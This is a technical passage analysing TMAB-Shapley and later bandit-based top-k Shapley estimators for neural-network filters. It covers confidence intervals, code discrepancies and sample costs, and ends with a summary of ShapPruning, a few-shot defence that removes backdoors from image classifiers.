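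The result does not necessarily conflict with *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022), which recommends the Banzhaf index for scoring training examples. That paper proves that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf index produces the rankings that withstand the largest errors in the measured scores. But the proof concerns pairs of players whose average contributions differ by at least some fixed amount at every coalition size. Training examples can come closer to meeting this condition, since a model trained on half of the data often still works. Two filters in a failed network both contribute almost nothing, so their contributions barely differ at most coalition sizes and the guarantee offers little protection.

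The problem comes from the probability of one half, and a sampler can avoid it by keeping more filters. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ran 100,000 trials on ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, each removing a random 5% of its 22,720 filters. For each test image, they recorded the margin, which is the raw output for the correct class minus the highest raw output for any other class. They used linear regression to estimate how much each filter adds to that margin. The resulting scores predicted the effect of removing new random sets of filters better than leave-one-out scores did, even when the regression used a fifth as many trials.

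A truncated order in Inception-v3 removes up to about 10% of the filters, so the average is also about 5%. The two methods therefore test filters in similarly damaged networks, although Shah and colleagues set the weights of removed filters to zero and score each image separately. They also found that scores fitted with 5% of the filters removed were better at predicting the effect of small removals, while scores fitted with 10% removed were better for large ones. A filter's importance thus depends partly on how much of the network is already missing, and Neuron Shapley averages it over the range from zero to about 10%.

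## The bandit rule that decides which filters to sample

TMAB-Shapley's second shortcut, after truncation, is the bandit rule. It stops sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top k, and keeps sampling filters near the boundary.

### Algorithm 1 step by step

Ghorbani and Zou present the method as Algorithm 1. The user supplies the filters, the score V, the truncation threshold and the number of filters to find, k (100 in all their experiments). The user also chooses a failure probability δ, the chance that a confidence interval misses the true value, and a tolerance ε, an error small enough to ignore.

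For each filter, the algorithm keeps a running average of its credits, which is the current estimate of its Shapley value, and a running variance. It also keeps a set U of filters that still need samples, and this set contains every filter at the start. The algorithm then repeats these steps until U is empty:

1. Shuffle all the filters into a random order and measure V for the intact network.
2. Remove the filters one at a time. If a filter is in U, measure V after removing it and credit the filter with the drop. If V has already fallen below the truncation threshold, credit it with zero instead.
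3. Update the filter's running average, its variance and its confidence interval.
4. Find the k-th largest of all current estimates. Put a filter in U if this number lies inside its interval, more than ε from either end.

The algorithm outputs an estimate for every filter, although the estimates for filters that left U early use fewer samples. Step 4 considers all filters each time, so a filter that has left U can return if the k-th largest estimate moves into its interval.

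A NeurIPS reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's submission called the pseudocode "unclear and/or wrong", partly because it did not clearly initialize the running score. The published version starts each order from the intact network's score, but it doesn't specify what happens to the running score when the algorithm passes a filter outside U, so the next filter in U has no earlier score to compare with. The pseudocode also checks whether the position j is in U, when it should check the filter at that position. The released code resolves both problems.

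### The confidence interval

The interval extends equally far above and below the estimate. For filter i, which has received t credits so far, the half-width is

half-width = √( 2 ln(2/δ) × variance / t ) + (7R/3) × ln(2/δ) / (t − 1)

where R is the range of possible contributions, from the smallest to the largest. The formula comes from Maurer and Pontil's work on the empirical Bernstein bound. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, explain that Hoeffding's inequality gives the same interval however much the samples vary. Bennett's inequality gives a narrower interval when the variance is small, but the user has to know the true variance. Their bound uses the variance of the samples instead, at the price of a second term more than seven times as large.

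The variance term shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, while the range term shrinks in proportion to the number itself. In the three-filter game from the introduction, filter B's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.137. With δ = 0.1 and R = 1, its variance term is 0.034 and its range term is 0.071 after 100 orders. After 10,000 orders, they are 0.0034 and 0.0007.

The range term protects against concluding too much from a few identical samples. Because of truncation, an Inception-v3 filter gets a credit of zero in about nine orders out of ten. After 20 orders, about one filter in eight has received only zeros (0.9 to the power 20 is 0.12), so its sample variance is zero. Without the range term, its interval would have no width, and the algorithm could stop sampling a critical filter before ever measuring its effect. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*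 reuses the bandit rule but with an interval from the normal distribution, which has no range term.

Ghorbani and Zou set R = 1 for every filter because removing a filter cannot change accuracy by more than 100 percentage points. Strictly, contributions between −1 and 1 have a range of 2, which would double the range term. In practice, any single filter's contributions probably span only a small part of that range, so R = 1 is already very cautious. *cb_aggregate.py* sets R to about 6.9 when the score is log probability and 10 when it is raw output.

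Two conditions of the theorem do not match its use here. Maurer and Pontil bound the error in only one direction, so a two-sided interval can fail with probability 2δ. The theorem also requires the number of samples to be fixed in advance, whereas TMAB-Shapley keeps recomputing the intervals and acts as soon as one of them excludes the k-th largest estimate. Repeated checks make an error more likely. If the algorithm sampled a filter forever with a fixed δ, its interval would eventually miss the true value. Statisticians have since developed empirical Bernstein intervals that remain valid however often they are checked.

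### When a filter leaves the set

Let d be the distance between a filter's estimate and the k-th largest estimate. By the rule in step 4, the filter stays in U as long as its half-width is greater than d + ε. The table shows how many samples a filter needs to leave U with δ = 0.05, ε = 0.0001 and R = 1, the settings of a test on SqueezeNet. These numbers are minimums because they count only the range term, which applies even if the filter's contributions never vary.

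| Distance from the k-th largest estimate, in percentage points | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 850 |
| 0.5 | 1,690 |
| 0.1 | 7,830 |
| 0.05 | 14,300 |
| 0 | 86,100 |

A filter far from the boundary therefore needs about a hundredth as many samples as one on the boundary. MC-Shapley is designed to estimate every filter to the same accuracy, so it needs the number of samples in the last row for each one.

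The last row always applies to at least one filter, because the k-th largest estimate is the centre of some filter's interval. That filter can leave U only when its interval's half-width falls to ε. TMAB-Shapley therefore needs enough orders to estimate the k-th filter to within ε, even if the top k are already clear. The bandit rule reduces the measurements in each order, but the algorithm still needs this many orders.

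In the three-filter game, suppose the user wants only the top filter (k = 1) and the running averages and variances already equal their true values. With δ = 0.1, the intervals of A and B stop overlapping after 51 orders, and A is then clearly the most important. But A's own estimate is the k-th largest, so A stays in U for about 3,800 orders with a tolerance of 0.01, and about 25 million with 0.0001. A stopping rule that compared the intervals of the two groups could stop after 51 orders.

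The loop can end only because of the tolerance. Without it, the k-th filter could never leave the set as long as its credits vary, because its interval would have some width and contain its own estimate. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* has this problem as printed, since it also continues until the set is empty but has no tolerance.

### Filters that have left the set

In the released code, a filter outside U still appears in every order. When its turn comes, *cb_run.py* removes it without measuring the score. This keeps the samples of the other filters fair. If the settled filters stayed in the network, the algorithm would test the remaining ones only with nearly all filters intact, and their values would move towards leave-one-out scores.

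Removing a settled filter can change V, so the last measured score may be out of date when *cb_run.py* reaches the next filter in U. The script therefore measures V both before and after removing that next filter. Suppose an order begins with filters F, G and H, and G has left U. The script measures V on the intact network, after removing F, after removing G, and after removing H. These four measurements give two samples, one for F and one for H. If G were still in U, they would also give a sample for G.

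Late in a run, when most filters have left U, nearly every sample takes two measurements, so the number of samples understates the amount of computation. The script checks for truncation only when it measures a filter, and it stops an order only after six low scores in a row. With few filters left in U, an order can therefore continue well past the point where the network has failed.

In the results file, *cb_run.py* records −1 for each settled filter to show that it was not measured in a given order. When averaging, *cb_aggregate.py* skips these entries but includes the zeros from truncation, which represent contributions assumed to be zero.

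### Sharing the work among 100 machines

Algorithm 1 is sequential because it updates U after each order and uses the new set in the next one. To save time, Ghorbani and Zou ran it on 100 machines, each with 12 processor cores. Each machine processed a separate order, and a "meta-process" updated all of them with the latest values and intervals.

In the released code, the machines communicate through files in a shared folder. Each copy of *cb_run.py* reads the list of filters in U before starting each order and saves its results after every ten orders. *cb_aggregate.py* runs in a continuous loop, collecting the results of all copies, computing the averages, variances and half-widths, and writing a new list. According to the instructions with Ghorbani and Zou's code, running *cb_run.py* on its own gives no bandit speed-up, because only *cb_aggregate.py* updates the list.

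Machines that share results this way often work with an outdated list. That wastes some measurements on filters that have already left U, but the extra samples are as valid as any others. A run of 3,000 orders on 100 machines gives each machine about 30 orders, so with these settings each would save its results only about three times. For roughly the first third of the run, every machine would measure every filter.

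The script's version of the rule also differs from the one in the paper:

| | Ghorbani and Zou | *cb_aggregate.py* |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability δ | 0.1 in the appendix, 0.05 for the SqueezeNet test | 0.2 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.0001 | none |
| Boundary | 100th largest estimate | 101st largest estimate |
| Stops when | no filter is left in U | one filter is left in U |

Without a tolerance, the boundary filter can never leave the set being sampled. Stopping when one filter is left deals with this problem, but it also removes the allowance for near-ties. If two filters have almost the same value as the boundary filter, the script continues until it can tell all three apart, which may take millions of orders. The bandit rule has no effect for the raw-output score, because the two scripts use different folder names and never find each other's files.

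### The test on SqueezeNet

Ghorbani and Zou compared how many samples MC-Shapley and TMAB-Shapley needed on SqueezeNet, using the same interval formula and tolerance for both. MC-Shapley needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. TMAB-Shapley needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters and a large number only for a small group with values close to the k-th largest. On average, TMAB-Shapley used 8.7% as many samples as MC-Shapley.

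Neuron Shapley equates using 8.7% of the samples with an elevenfold reduction in forward passes. If the SqueezeNet code measured the score twice after a settled filter, as *cb_run.py* does, those samples would require up to 17.4% of the measurements. Computation would then fall by a factor of between six and eleven.

Much of the sampling MC-Shapley needs in this test is due to the choice of R. With δ = 0.05, the range term alone requires 86,000 samples, close to the 100,000 that MC-Shapley needed, so the filters' actual variation accounts for only a small part of the total. If an experimenter could justify R = 0.1, the range term would require about 8,600 samples. The elevenfold saving therefore applies to one network with one very cautious interval, and a different interval could make it larger or smaller.

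The values from the two methods agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.988 and an R² of 0.975. Ghorbani and Zou take this as a sign that the empirical Bernstein intervals overstate the error. The interval for a filter with 10,000 samples has a half-width of at least 0.09 percentage points, while the average SqueezeNet filter has a value of less than 0.02. If the real errors were that large, the two rankings would be unlikely to agree so closely.

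The rank correlation and R² are calculated over all 2,976 filters, but the algorithm's purpose is to find the top 100. A rank correlation depends mostly on the many ordinary filters, while R² depends heavily on the few with very large values. Either can be high even if the two methods disagree about which filters fall just inside or outside the top 100. A direct test would count how many filters appear in both methods' top 100, but the paper doesn't report that number.

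### Why the Inception-v3 list has no certificate

The main run on Inception-v3 had 3,000 orders, and Ghorbani and Zou write that it converged. They do not check this against their stopping rule, but a reader can do so using their formula and settings.

With δ = 0.1, R = 1 and t samples, the range term is 6.99/(t − 1). The 100th filter can leave U only when its half-width falls to 0.0001. This takes about 70,000 samples even if the filter's contributions never vary, and about 171,000 if they have a standard deviation of one percentage point.

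No filter can have more than 3,000 samples after 3,000 orders, so every half-width is at least 0.0023. That is 23 times the tolerance and more than 50 times the average filter's value of about 0.00004 (0.74/17,216). U therefore still contained at least one filter, so the loop in Algorithm 1 would have continued. The run must have ended for some other reason, which the paper does not give.

The looser rule in *cb_aggregate.py* is unlikely to explain this. With δ = 0.2, each half-width after 3,000 orders is at least 0.0018. For only one filter to be left, every other filter's estimate would have to differ from the 101st largest by more than 0.18 percentage points. A gap that wide on both sides would be surprising among more than 17,000 filters, most of which have values near zero.

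The top-100 list therefore lacks the guarantee that the algorithm would give if it ran to completion, but it may still be largely right, especially at the top. Consider a filter whose removal lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points whenever it comes early enough to count, which happens in one order out of ten. Its value is 0.01, and the standard deviation of its credits is 0.03. After 3,000 orders, the half-width of its confidence interval is 0.0037, so the interval extends down to 0.0063. The filter could fall outside the top 100 only if 100 other filters were worth at least that much each, or 0.63 in total. That is more than the total of about 0.54 that all the filters share when an order stops at 20% accuracy, although negative values for other filters could make up the difference.

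The ranking of ordinary filters is much less reliable. Suppose removing one changes the number of correctly classified images by one out of 128, again in one order out of ten. The standard error after 3,000 orders is then about 0.00005, roughly the same as the average filter's value. Filters near 100th place fall between these two cases, and how many are in the wrong group depends on how close together their values are.

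These intervals are also too weak to certify the whole list. Counting both ends, each interval can fail with a probability of up to 20%, so with 17,216 filters, about 3,400 intervals could miss their true values without contradicting the theorem. Maurer and Pontil give a version of the theorem that covers many quantities at once by dividing δ by their number. For Inception-v3, this raises the number of samples for the range term from 70,000 to about 300,000. Applying the same crude correction for a check after every order raises it to about 600,000.

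The wide intervals also limit how much computation the bandit rule could have saved in this run. A filter with a value near zero leaves U only if the 100th largest estimate is greater than the filter's half-width. After 1,000 orders, every half-width is at least 0.007, so the top 100 filters would need a combined value of at least 0.70, almost the network's entire accuracy. After 3,000 orders, the required total falls to 0.23, which is more plausible but still a large share for 100 filters. Most filters therefore probably stayed in U for much of the run, and most of the savings probably came from truncation.

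### Time and number of passes

The Inception-v3 run took 21 hours, or 2,100 machine-hours across the cluster. Ghorbani and Zou report 19 hours for neuron conductance, the gradient-based alternative. They report about 45 million forward passes through the network for Neuron Shapley and about 46 million forward and backward passes for conductance.

The figure of 45 million is ten times the roughly 4.5 million measurements that 3,000 truncated orders require, and the running time fits the lower figure better. If 4.5 million measurements took 2,100 machine-hours, each took about 1.7 seconds, which is believable for a batch of 128 images on 12 processor cores. With 45 million, each batch would have to take 0.17 seconds.

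The comparison with conductance therefore depends on what counts as a pass. Neuron Shapley used about a tenth as many passes as conductance if a pass is one batch. Counted by image, it used 576 million passes, but the paper doesn't say how many images each conductance pass covers. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that conductance can be computed much faster than the paper suggests. Ghorbani and Zou replied that the reviewer's faster version takes a similar amount of computation to their own.

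Running the algorithm to its stated stopping point would take much longer. At the main run's time per order, 70,000 orders would take about 20 days on the same 100 machines. That is a high estimate for that many orders, because later orders should be shorter once the bandit rule has dropped most filters.

### Earlier work and the missing guarantee

The NeurIPS reviewers liked the combination of techniques but questioned its novelty. One pointed to the *CONSORT reward structures report* from ARENA, Australia's renewable energy agency, as an earlier use of bandits to estimate Shapley values. The report concerns a trial on Bruny Island in which households' batteries supported the electricity network. The project used the Shapley value as its model for dividing payments among the households, and developed approximations because the exact calculation was infeasible.

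Ghorbani and Zou thanked the reviewer and promised to cite and discuss the report, but the published paper does neither. It still describes itself as the first work, to its authors' knowledge, to use a bandit for this purpose. The meta-review listed "not the most novel method" among the paper's weaknesses and recorded "weak but unanimous support for acceptance".

Another reviewer was more concerned about the lack of theory. Plain Monte Carlo sampling has known error bounds, but the submission did not prove how many samples the bandit version needs or that its loop always ends. The reviewer recommended using established best-arm identification methods instead of a new algorithm. The reviewer also noted that the histogram of samples per filter does not prove that the total number of samples is smaller. The average of 8.7% largely answers this point for SqueezeNet.

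Ghorbani and Zou replied that they could add guarantees. Each filter's contributions lie between −1 and 1, so they expected to adapt existing regret bounds directly. Regret is the reward a player loses by pulling inferior arms, which doesn't matter when the goal is only to find the best arms. For top-k identification, the useful guarantee is a bound on the number of samples needed to find the right filters with a given probability. The published paper contains neither kind of bound.

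*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes the form such a guarantee takes. With probability at least 1 − δ, no filter on the list has a true value more than ε below that of the real k-th filter, and no filter left off the list has a true value more than ε above it. Near-ties can therefore fall on either side of the boundary, so an algorithm need not estimate the k-th filter's value to within ε before it stops. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives this kind of guarantee for input features by treating them as the arms of a bandit.

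## Later algorithms for finding the top k

TMAB-Shapley can stop only when it has estimated the k-th filter's value to within the tolerance, even if it could have identified the top k much earlier. Later top-k algorithms drop this requirement or work within a fixed number of samples. Most tests of these algorithms have used small games, but one group applied a related method to whole networks.

### Fixed budget and fixed confidence

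A fixed-budget search returns k players after T evaluations of V, while a fixed-confidence search runs until its chance of error is at most δ. TMAB-Shapley is designed as a fixed-confidence method, but its main run on Inception-v3 ended long before it met the stopping condition, so in practice that run had a fixed budget.

In 2021, Kolpaczki and colleagues treated each player in a cooperative game as a bandit arm, which let them apply existing top-k bandit algorithms unmodified. To pull a player's arm, the algorithm picks a coalition size from 0 to n − 1, all equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size from the other players. The probability of picking each coalition therefore equals its weight in the Shapley formula. The algorithm then measures V for the coalition with and without the player.

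Each pull takes two evaluations, whereas a removal order gives almost one sample per evaluation. But with pulls, the algorithm can sample one player any number of times without sampling the others.

### Three rules for choosing the next player

Kolpaczki and colleagues adapted two existing bandit algorithms and added one of their own. All three favour players near the boundary of the top k, but they define "near" differently.

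Gap-based Exploration (Gap-E) gives each player an estimated gap Δ. For a player currently in the top k, Δ is the distance down to the (k+1)-th largest estimate. For any other player, it is the distance up to the k-th largest. The algorithm then samples the player with the highest value of

−Δ + c √( T / (H × t) )

where t is the number of samples the player already has and c is a constant. The first term favours players near the boundary, and the second favours players with few samples. H measures the difficulty of the problem and is the sum of 1/Δ² over all players, using the true gaps. A user can't know these gaps in advance, because they depend on the values that the search is meant to find.

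After each phase of sampling, Successive Accepts and Rejects (SAR) accepts the players it can reliably predict are in the top k and rejects those it can reliably predict are not. It samples only the remaining players in later phases.

Border Uncertainty Sampling (BUS) places the boundary of the top k halfway between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest estimates. It multiplies each player's distance from the boundary by the number of samples that player has, then samples the player with the smallest product. For example, it samples a player at distance 0.02 with 10 samples (product 0.2) before one at distance 0.01 with 30 samples (product 0.3). BUS needs neither H nor a budget, so the user can stop it at any time. It has no theoretical guarantee, and it does not account for how much a player's contributions vary.

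Kolpaczki and colleagues first compared the three with uniform sampling on simulated players, drawing each player's contributions from a bell curve. The task was to find the top 10 of up to 100 players, with neighbouring values 0.006 apart, using at most 1,000 samples. BUS found the largest share of the top 10 at every budget, number of players and level of noise they tried. Gap-E may not have been well tuned, though. They set H to 10,000, while the true gaps in the 100-player simulation give about 88,000, so the term that favours rarely sampled players was about three times too large for the chosen c.

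The second test used real cooperative games, each a sum of simple games in which a set of players earns a reward only when all its members are present. BUS still did best, but by a smaller margin, and uniform sampling was not much worse. These games are closer to a neural network than the first simulation because a player's contribution depends on which other players are present.

### A guarantee that would take 47,000 years

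Kolpaczki and colleagues also proved how many evaluations uniform sampling needs. Suppose that the k-th and (k+1)-th largest values are at least ε apart. If every estimate is within ε/2 of its true value, the top k players also have the k highest estimates. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each player gives a sufficient number of evaluations:

evaluations = (4 n r² / ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

where r is the range of the contributions. For Inception-v3, take n = 17,216, r = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the tolerance that Ghorbani and Zou used. The formula gives about 9 × 10¹³ evaluations, or 2.5 billion samples per filter. That is about 20 million times as many evaluations as the main run made. At the speed of that run, it would take the same 100 machines about 47,000 years.

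A second version of the guarantee uses the variance of the contributions instead of their range, but the number of evaluations it requires grows with n², and it does no better here. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, it requires about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ evaluations. If the estimates followed a bell curve, about 820,000 samples per filter would be enough for the same standard deviation and confidence, about 3,000 times fewer than the first guarantee requires. Worst-case guarantees must also hold for much less well-behaved contributions, so they are a poor guide to how many samples a search needs in practice.

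Even 820,000 samples per filter is far too many to be practical, and the required number depends heavily on the gap between the 100th and 101st filters. If they differed by only 0.00001, both guarantees would require 100 times as many evaluations. If they were exactly tied, no number would be enough. An algorithm designed to guarantee the exact top k can therefore spend nearly all its time separating filters whose difference doesn't matter to the user.

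### SHAP@k and approximately correct lists

*SHAP@k*, published in final form in 2024, avoids this problem by accepting near-ties. Kariyappa and colleagues at JPMorganChase developed it for lenders in the United States, who must give a rejected applicant up to four main reasons for the decision. The players are the features of the application, such as income or recent missed payments, and V is the model's output. The order of the reasons does not matter, nor do the exact Shapley values of the features.

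The algorithm has to return an approximately correct list with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a list meets two conditions, called inclusion and exclusion. Inclusion requires every player on the list to have a value of at least φ_k − ε, where φ_k is the true k-th largest value, and exclusion requires every other player to have a value of at most φ_k + ε. A 2023 version of *SHAP@k* required only inclusion, which is too weak on its own. If three players have values of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, and k is 2, then φ_k is 0.10. A list of the two weaker players satisfies inclusion but fails exclusion, because it omits the most important player.

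The search begins with a minimum number of samples for every player, then repeats four steps:

1. Put the k players with the highest estimates in a group called High and the rest in a group called Low.
2. Find the player h in High whose confidence interval reaches lowest, and the player ℓ in Low whose interval reaches highest.
3. Stop if the top of ℓ's interval is no more than ε above the bottom of h's.
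4. Otherwise, take another sample of both h and ℓ.

The players h and ℓ are the pair most likely to be in the wrong groups. Once their intervals overlap by no more than ε, the same holds for every other pair across the two groups, so no other player's interval needs to be narrowed. This stopping rule and the choice of pair come from LUCB, an earlier bandit algorithm.

In the three-filter game from the introduction, with k = 1 and δ = 0.1, this search could stop after 30 samples of each filter. If the estimates equalled the true values, the lower end of A's interval would be 0.45, and the upper ends of B's and C's would be 0.19. TMAB-Shapley would continue for about 3,800 orders with a tolerance of 0.01.

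*SHAP@k* reports the number of evaluations needed to find the top four features of a credit application, with ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The baseline samples until every feature's interval is at most ε wide.

| Dataset | Features | Baseline | SHAP@k | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 2,082,265 | 52,047 | 40 times |
| HELOC | 23 | 748,727 | 25,471 | 29 times |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 246,052 | 16,662 | 15 times |
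| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 108,292 | 4,328 | 25 times |

Much of the saving seems to come from the stopping rule. Kariyappa and colleagues also tried the rule with KernelSHAP, which estimates all values together by regression and so can't sample two players on their own. The rule alone reduced KernelSHAP's evaluations by a factor of 6 to 12. The sampling version needs more evaluations if the user also wants the top four in the right order (about twice as many on German Credit), but still 13 to 20 times fewer than the baseline.

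The ratios depend heavily on the baseline. The 2023 version used the same datasets, ε and δ, but reported reductions of only 3 to 14 times for the sampling method. Its baseline needed between a tenth and about a fifth as many evaluations as the later version's baseline.

The method assumes unbiased estimates, so if it were applied to filters with truncated removal orders, its guarantee would cover the truncated values, not the true ones. Its intervals also come from the bell-curve approximation and have no range term, so they have zero width when all of a filter's samples are equal. In Inception-v3, truncation would leave about four of the 100 most critical filters with only zeros in their first 30 samples, and the algorithm would stop sampling them.

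### Comparing players in the same coalition

SHAP@k improves the choice of players to sample. In 2025, Kolpaczki and colleagues looked at which coalitions to use, and found that the best choice depends on whether the aim is accurate values or a correct list. The average squared error of the estimates depends only on the variance of each player's contributions. A top-k list goes wrong when a player i that belongs on it gets a lower estimate than a player j that doesn't, and the chance of that depends on the variance of the difference between their contributions:

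variance of difference = σ_i² + σ_j² − 2 × covariance

If the contributions of i and j tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, so the difference between them varies less. An algorithm can then rank the two players correctly while both estimates are still inaccurate.

Sampling filters in the same coalitions could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to rank them. Suppose that removing filter F lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points in any network that still works, and removing filter G lowers it by 9. Their Shapley values are about 0.010 and 0.009, because about nine out of ten randomly sized coalitions are failed networks in which neither filter contributes anything. If F and G are sampled in separate coalitions, often one is measured in a failed network and the other in a working one. The difference between their measured contributions then has a standard deviation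 of 0.040, forty times the difference in their values, and ranking them correctly with 97.5% probability takes about 6,300 samples of each. If they share every coalition, one working network is enough to rank them, and 35 coalitions include at least one with 97.5% probability. The actual saving would be smaller, because the effects of real filters vary from one damaged network to another.

Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS) uses this idea. In each round, it picks a size from 0 to n with equal probability, picks a random coalition S of that size, and measures V(S). It then changes S by one player at a time, either removing a player in S and recording the drop in value or adding a player outside S and recording the gain. In the three-filter game, suppose S contains A and B, so V(S) is 0.60.

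| Change to S | V after the change | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0.10 | A gets 0.50 |
| Remove B | 0.40 | B gets 0.20 |
| Add C | 0.90 | C gets 0.30 |

A round takes n + 1 evaluations and gives one sample for each of the n players, the same rate as a complete removal order. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the average over many rounds is the Shapley value. They expect the covariance between players to be positive in most games, and prove that it is positive in a game where V is 1 with all players present and 0 otherwise. In a removal order, by contrast, the credits always add to the same total on a given set of images, so a large credit for one player leaves less for the others.

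Two variants of CMCS add a bandit rule after a warm-up, which lasts 30 rounds in the tests of CMCS@K. CMCS@K samples the same pair of players that SHAP@k would choose, but uses the same coalition for both. Greedy CMCS considers every pair with one player inside the current top k and one outside, and estimates the probability that the two are in the wrong groups. It always samples the pair with the highest probability, never the pair with the lowest, and includes each of the others with a chance that rises with this probability. It keeps a running mean and variance of the difference for every pair of players, which is easy with 20 players but would mean tracking about 148 million pairs for Inception-v3.

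### Accurate values and correct lists

Kolpaczki and colleagues tested these methods on games with 10 to 20 players, few enough that the exact Shapley values could be computed. The players were input features, and V was either a model's output for one input or the accuracy of a model trained on only the features in the coalition. They measured a list's error as the smallest ε for which the list would meet SHAP@k's two conditions.

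When the parts of CMCS were added one at a time, the error fell once all players had coalitions of the same size, and again once they shared the same coalition. It fell most when the algorithm also reused V(S) for all players instead of measuring it again for each. Choosing players selectively then halved the error at larger budgets.

Comparing CMCS with sampling from ordinary removal orders isolates the effect of sharing coalitions. Both methods get nearly one sample per evaluation, and their average squared errors over all values were almost the same, as the theory predicts, but CMCS produced clearly better top-k lists. KernelSHAP and a stratified sampling method were the best two both at estimating all values and at finding the top k, but their order differed between the tasks. CMCS was close to the best at finding the top k but weaker at estimating all values. The close agreement across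 all values in TMAB-Shapley's SqueezeNet test is therefore weak evidence about its top-100 list.

To reach a fixed confidence level, CMCS@K needed 9% to 25% fewer evaluations than SHAP@k in all ten games. Plain CMCS, which samples every player equally, needed two to five times as many as SHAP@k. In these games, choosing which players to sample therefore saved more evaluations than sharing coalitions did.

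For five of the games, the table shows the number of possible coalitions and the average number of evaluations with k = 5, ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.01.

| Game | Players | Possible coalitions | SHAP@k | CMCS@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | 1,024 | 3,723 | 2,976 |
| Wine | 13 | 8,192 | 34,953 | 29,913 |
| Adult | 14 | 16,384 | 38,998 | 30,995 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 65,536 | 15,124 | 12,000 |
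| German credit | 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,939 | 16,437 |

In six of the ten games, including the first three, measuring every coalition once would have given the exact values with fewer evaluations than either method used. The same is true of the smallest credit dataset in *SHAP@k*, whose 11 features have 2,048 coalitions. The tests still show which algorithm uses its samples better, but a user would have no reason to sample in these cases.

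These tests were all much smaller than a convolutional network such as Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters. The 2021 simulations had at most 100 players, *SHAP@k* at most 61 and CMCS at most 20. Inception-v3 also differs because most of its coalitions are failed networks, so a round of CMCS would usually take 17,217 evaluations to find contributions close to zero. An experimenter could avoid this by measuring V(S) first and skipping the round if the network has failed. Ten rounds would then take about 17,000 evaluations, nearly all in the one round where the network works. Ten truncated removal orders take about as many evaluations and give about as many useful samples, but those samples don't share a coalition. This version of CMCS seems worth trying on filters, although the tests so far don't show how well it would work.

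### ShapPruning and hidden backdoors

In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) tested a top-k method on whole networks to remove backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a network's training so that it works normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square. They used the attack's success rate as V, meaning the share of images with the trigger that produce the attacker's answer, so the neurons with the highest Shapley values are those the backdoor depends on most.

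ShapPruning truncates each removal order when the success rate falls below a threshold, such as 20%.

The first is that it discards the contributions it skips, while TMAB-Shapley counts them as zeros. Guan and colleagues argue that when there are only a few orders, the zeros make an important neuron look weak if it comes late in most of them. Suppose two neurons have the same effect whenever they come early enough to count, but in 50 orders one comes early eight times and the other only twice. Counting the zeros makes the first neuron's estimate four times as high as the second's, while discarding the skipped contributions makes the two estimates about the same.

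ShapPruning also stops using purely random orders after a while. It divides the neurons into the current leaders and the rest, then builds each new order one neuron at a time. At each step, it picks a random leader with high probability and a random neuron from the rest otherwise. This is an "epsilon-greedy" rule, in which epsilon is the probability of picking from the rest. The leaders come early in most orders, so the algorithm measures them more often.

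### 46 against 27

Guan and colleagues compared ShapPruning with TMAB-Shapley using 50 orders each. ShapPruning used random orders for the first 30, then an epsilon of 0.5 for the next ten and 0.3 after that. As a reference, they ran plain Monte Carlo sampling with 5,000 orders. Of ShapPruning's top 50 neurons, 46 were in the reference top 70, compared with 27 of TMAB-Shapley's. They attribute the difference to the Bernstein bound, which they say is too conservative and takes too long to rule out unimportant neurons.

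The arithmetic supports them. With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, TMAB-Shapley's confidence interval has a half-width of at least 0.143 after 50 samples, so a neuron with an estimate of zero can leave the sampled set only if the 50th largest estimate is above 0.143. The top 50 neurons would then have a combined value of more than 7, but the success rate can't fall by more than 1, so other neurons would need large negative values to make up the difference. At most seven neurons could be far enough above the boundary to leave the sampled set. The bandit rule can therefore exclude almost no neurons in 50 orders, and TMAB-Shapley amounts to plain sampling with truncation.

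The test is therefore good evidence that TMAB-Shapley is a poor choice for a very small budget, but it doesn't show how the method performs when the budget is large enough for its bandit rule to take effect. The test also changes discarding and reordering together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The criterion is fairly lenient, since a neuron placed in the top 50 counts as correct even if its reference rank is 70.

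Both changes that give ShapPruning its advantage also distort the Shapley value. Discarding averages a neuron's contribution only over networks that still work. In the three-filter game, with a threshold of 0.20, the algorithm measures A in all six removal orders, so A's value stays at 0.533. It measures B in only three, because in the others the network has already failed when B's turn comes. B's average over those three is 0.267, twice its Shapley value, and C's is the same. The three values now add up to 1.07 instead of 0.80, and A's value is twice B's instead of four times. The ranking stays the same in this example, but it could change in a larger network, where discarding raises some neurons' values more than others.

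Reordering changes the coalitions. The algorithm tests the leaders mostly in networks where few neurons are missing, and those few are mostly other leaders. The first leader in an order gets a leave-one-out score. There are also fewer chances to correct the score of a neuron that does badly by chance in the first 30 orders. The agreement of 46 out of 50 suggests that in this network, these distortions did less harm than the noise in 50 ordinary orders. Reordering may therefore suit a user who only needs to find the neurons behind a backdoor, but dividing a score among all the neurons requires an estimator of the Shapley value itself.

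The rough ranking was good enough for removing backdoors. With one clean image per class, Guan and colleagues pruned about 1% of the neurons and briefly retrained the network on those images. The attack's success rate fell from over 90% to below 1% in all ten combinations of attack, dataset and network. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in seven of them (it rose slightly in one) and by 2.9 points in the worst case. On a dataset of traffic signs, for example, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 0.5%, and accuracy from 97.0% to 96.9%. An earlier method that prunes neurons by their activity had to remove about 25% of them. Because the network was retrained, the results don't come from pruning alone, but the other defences mostly did much worse with the same few images.

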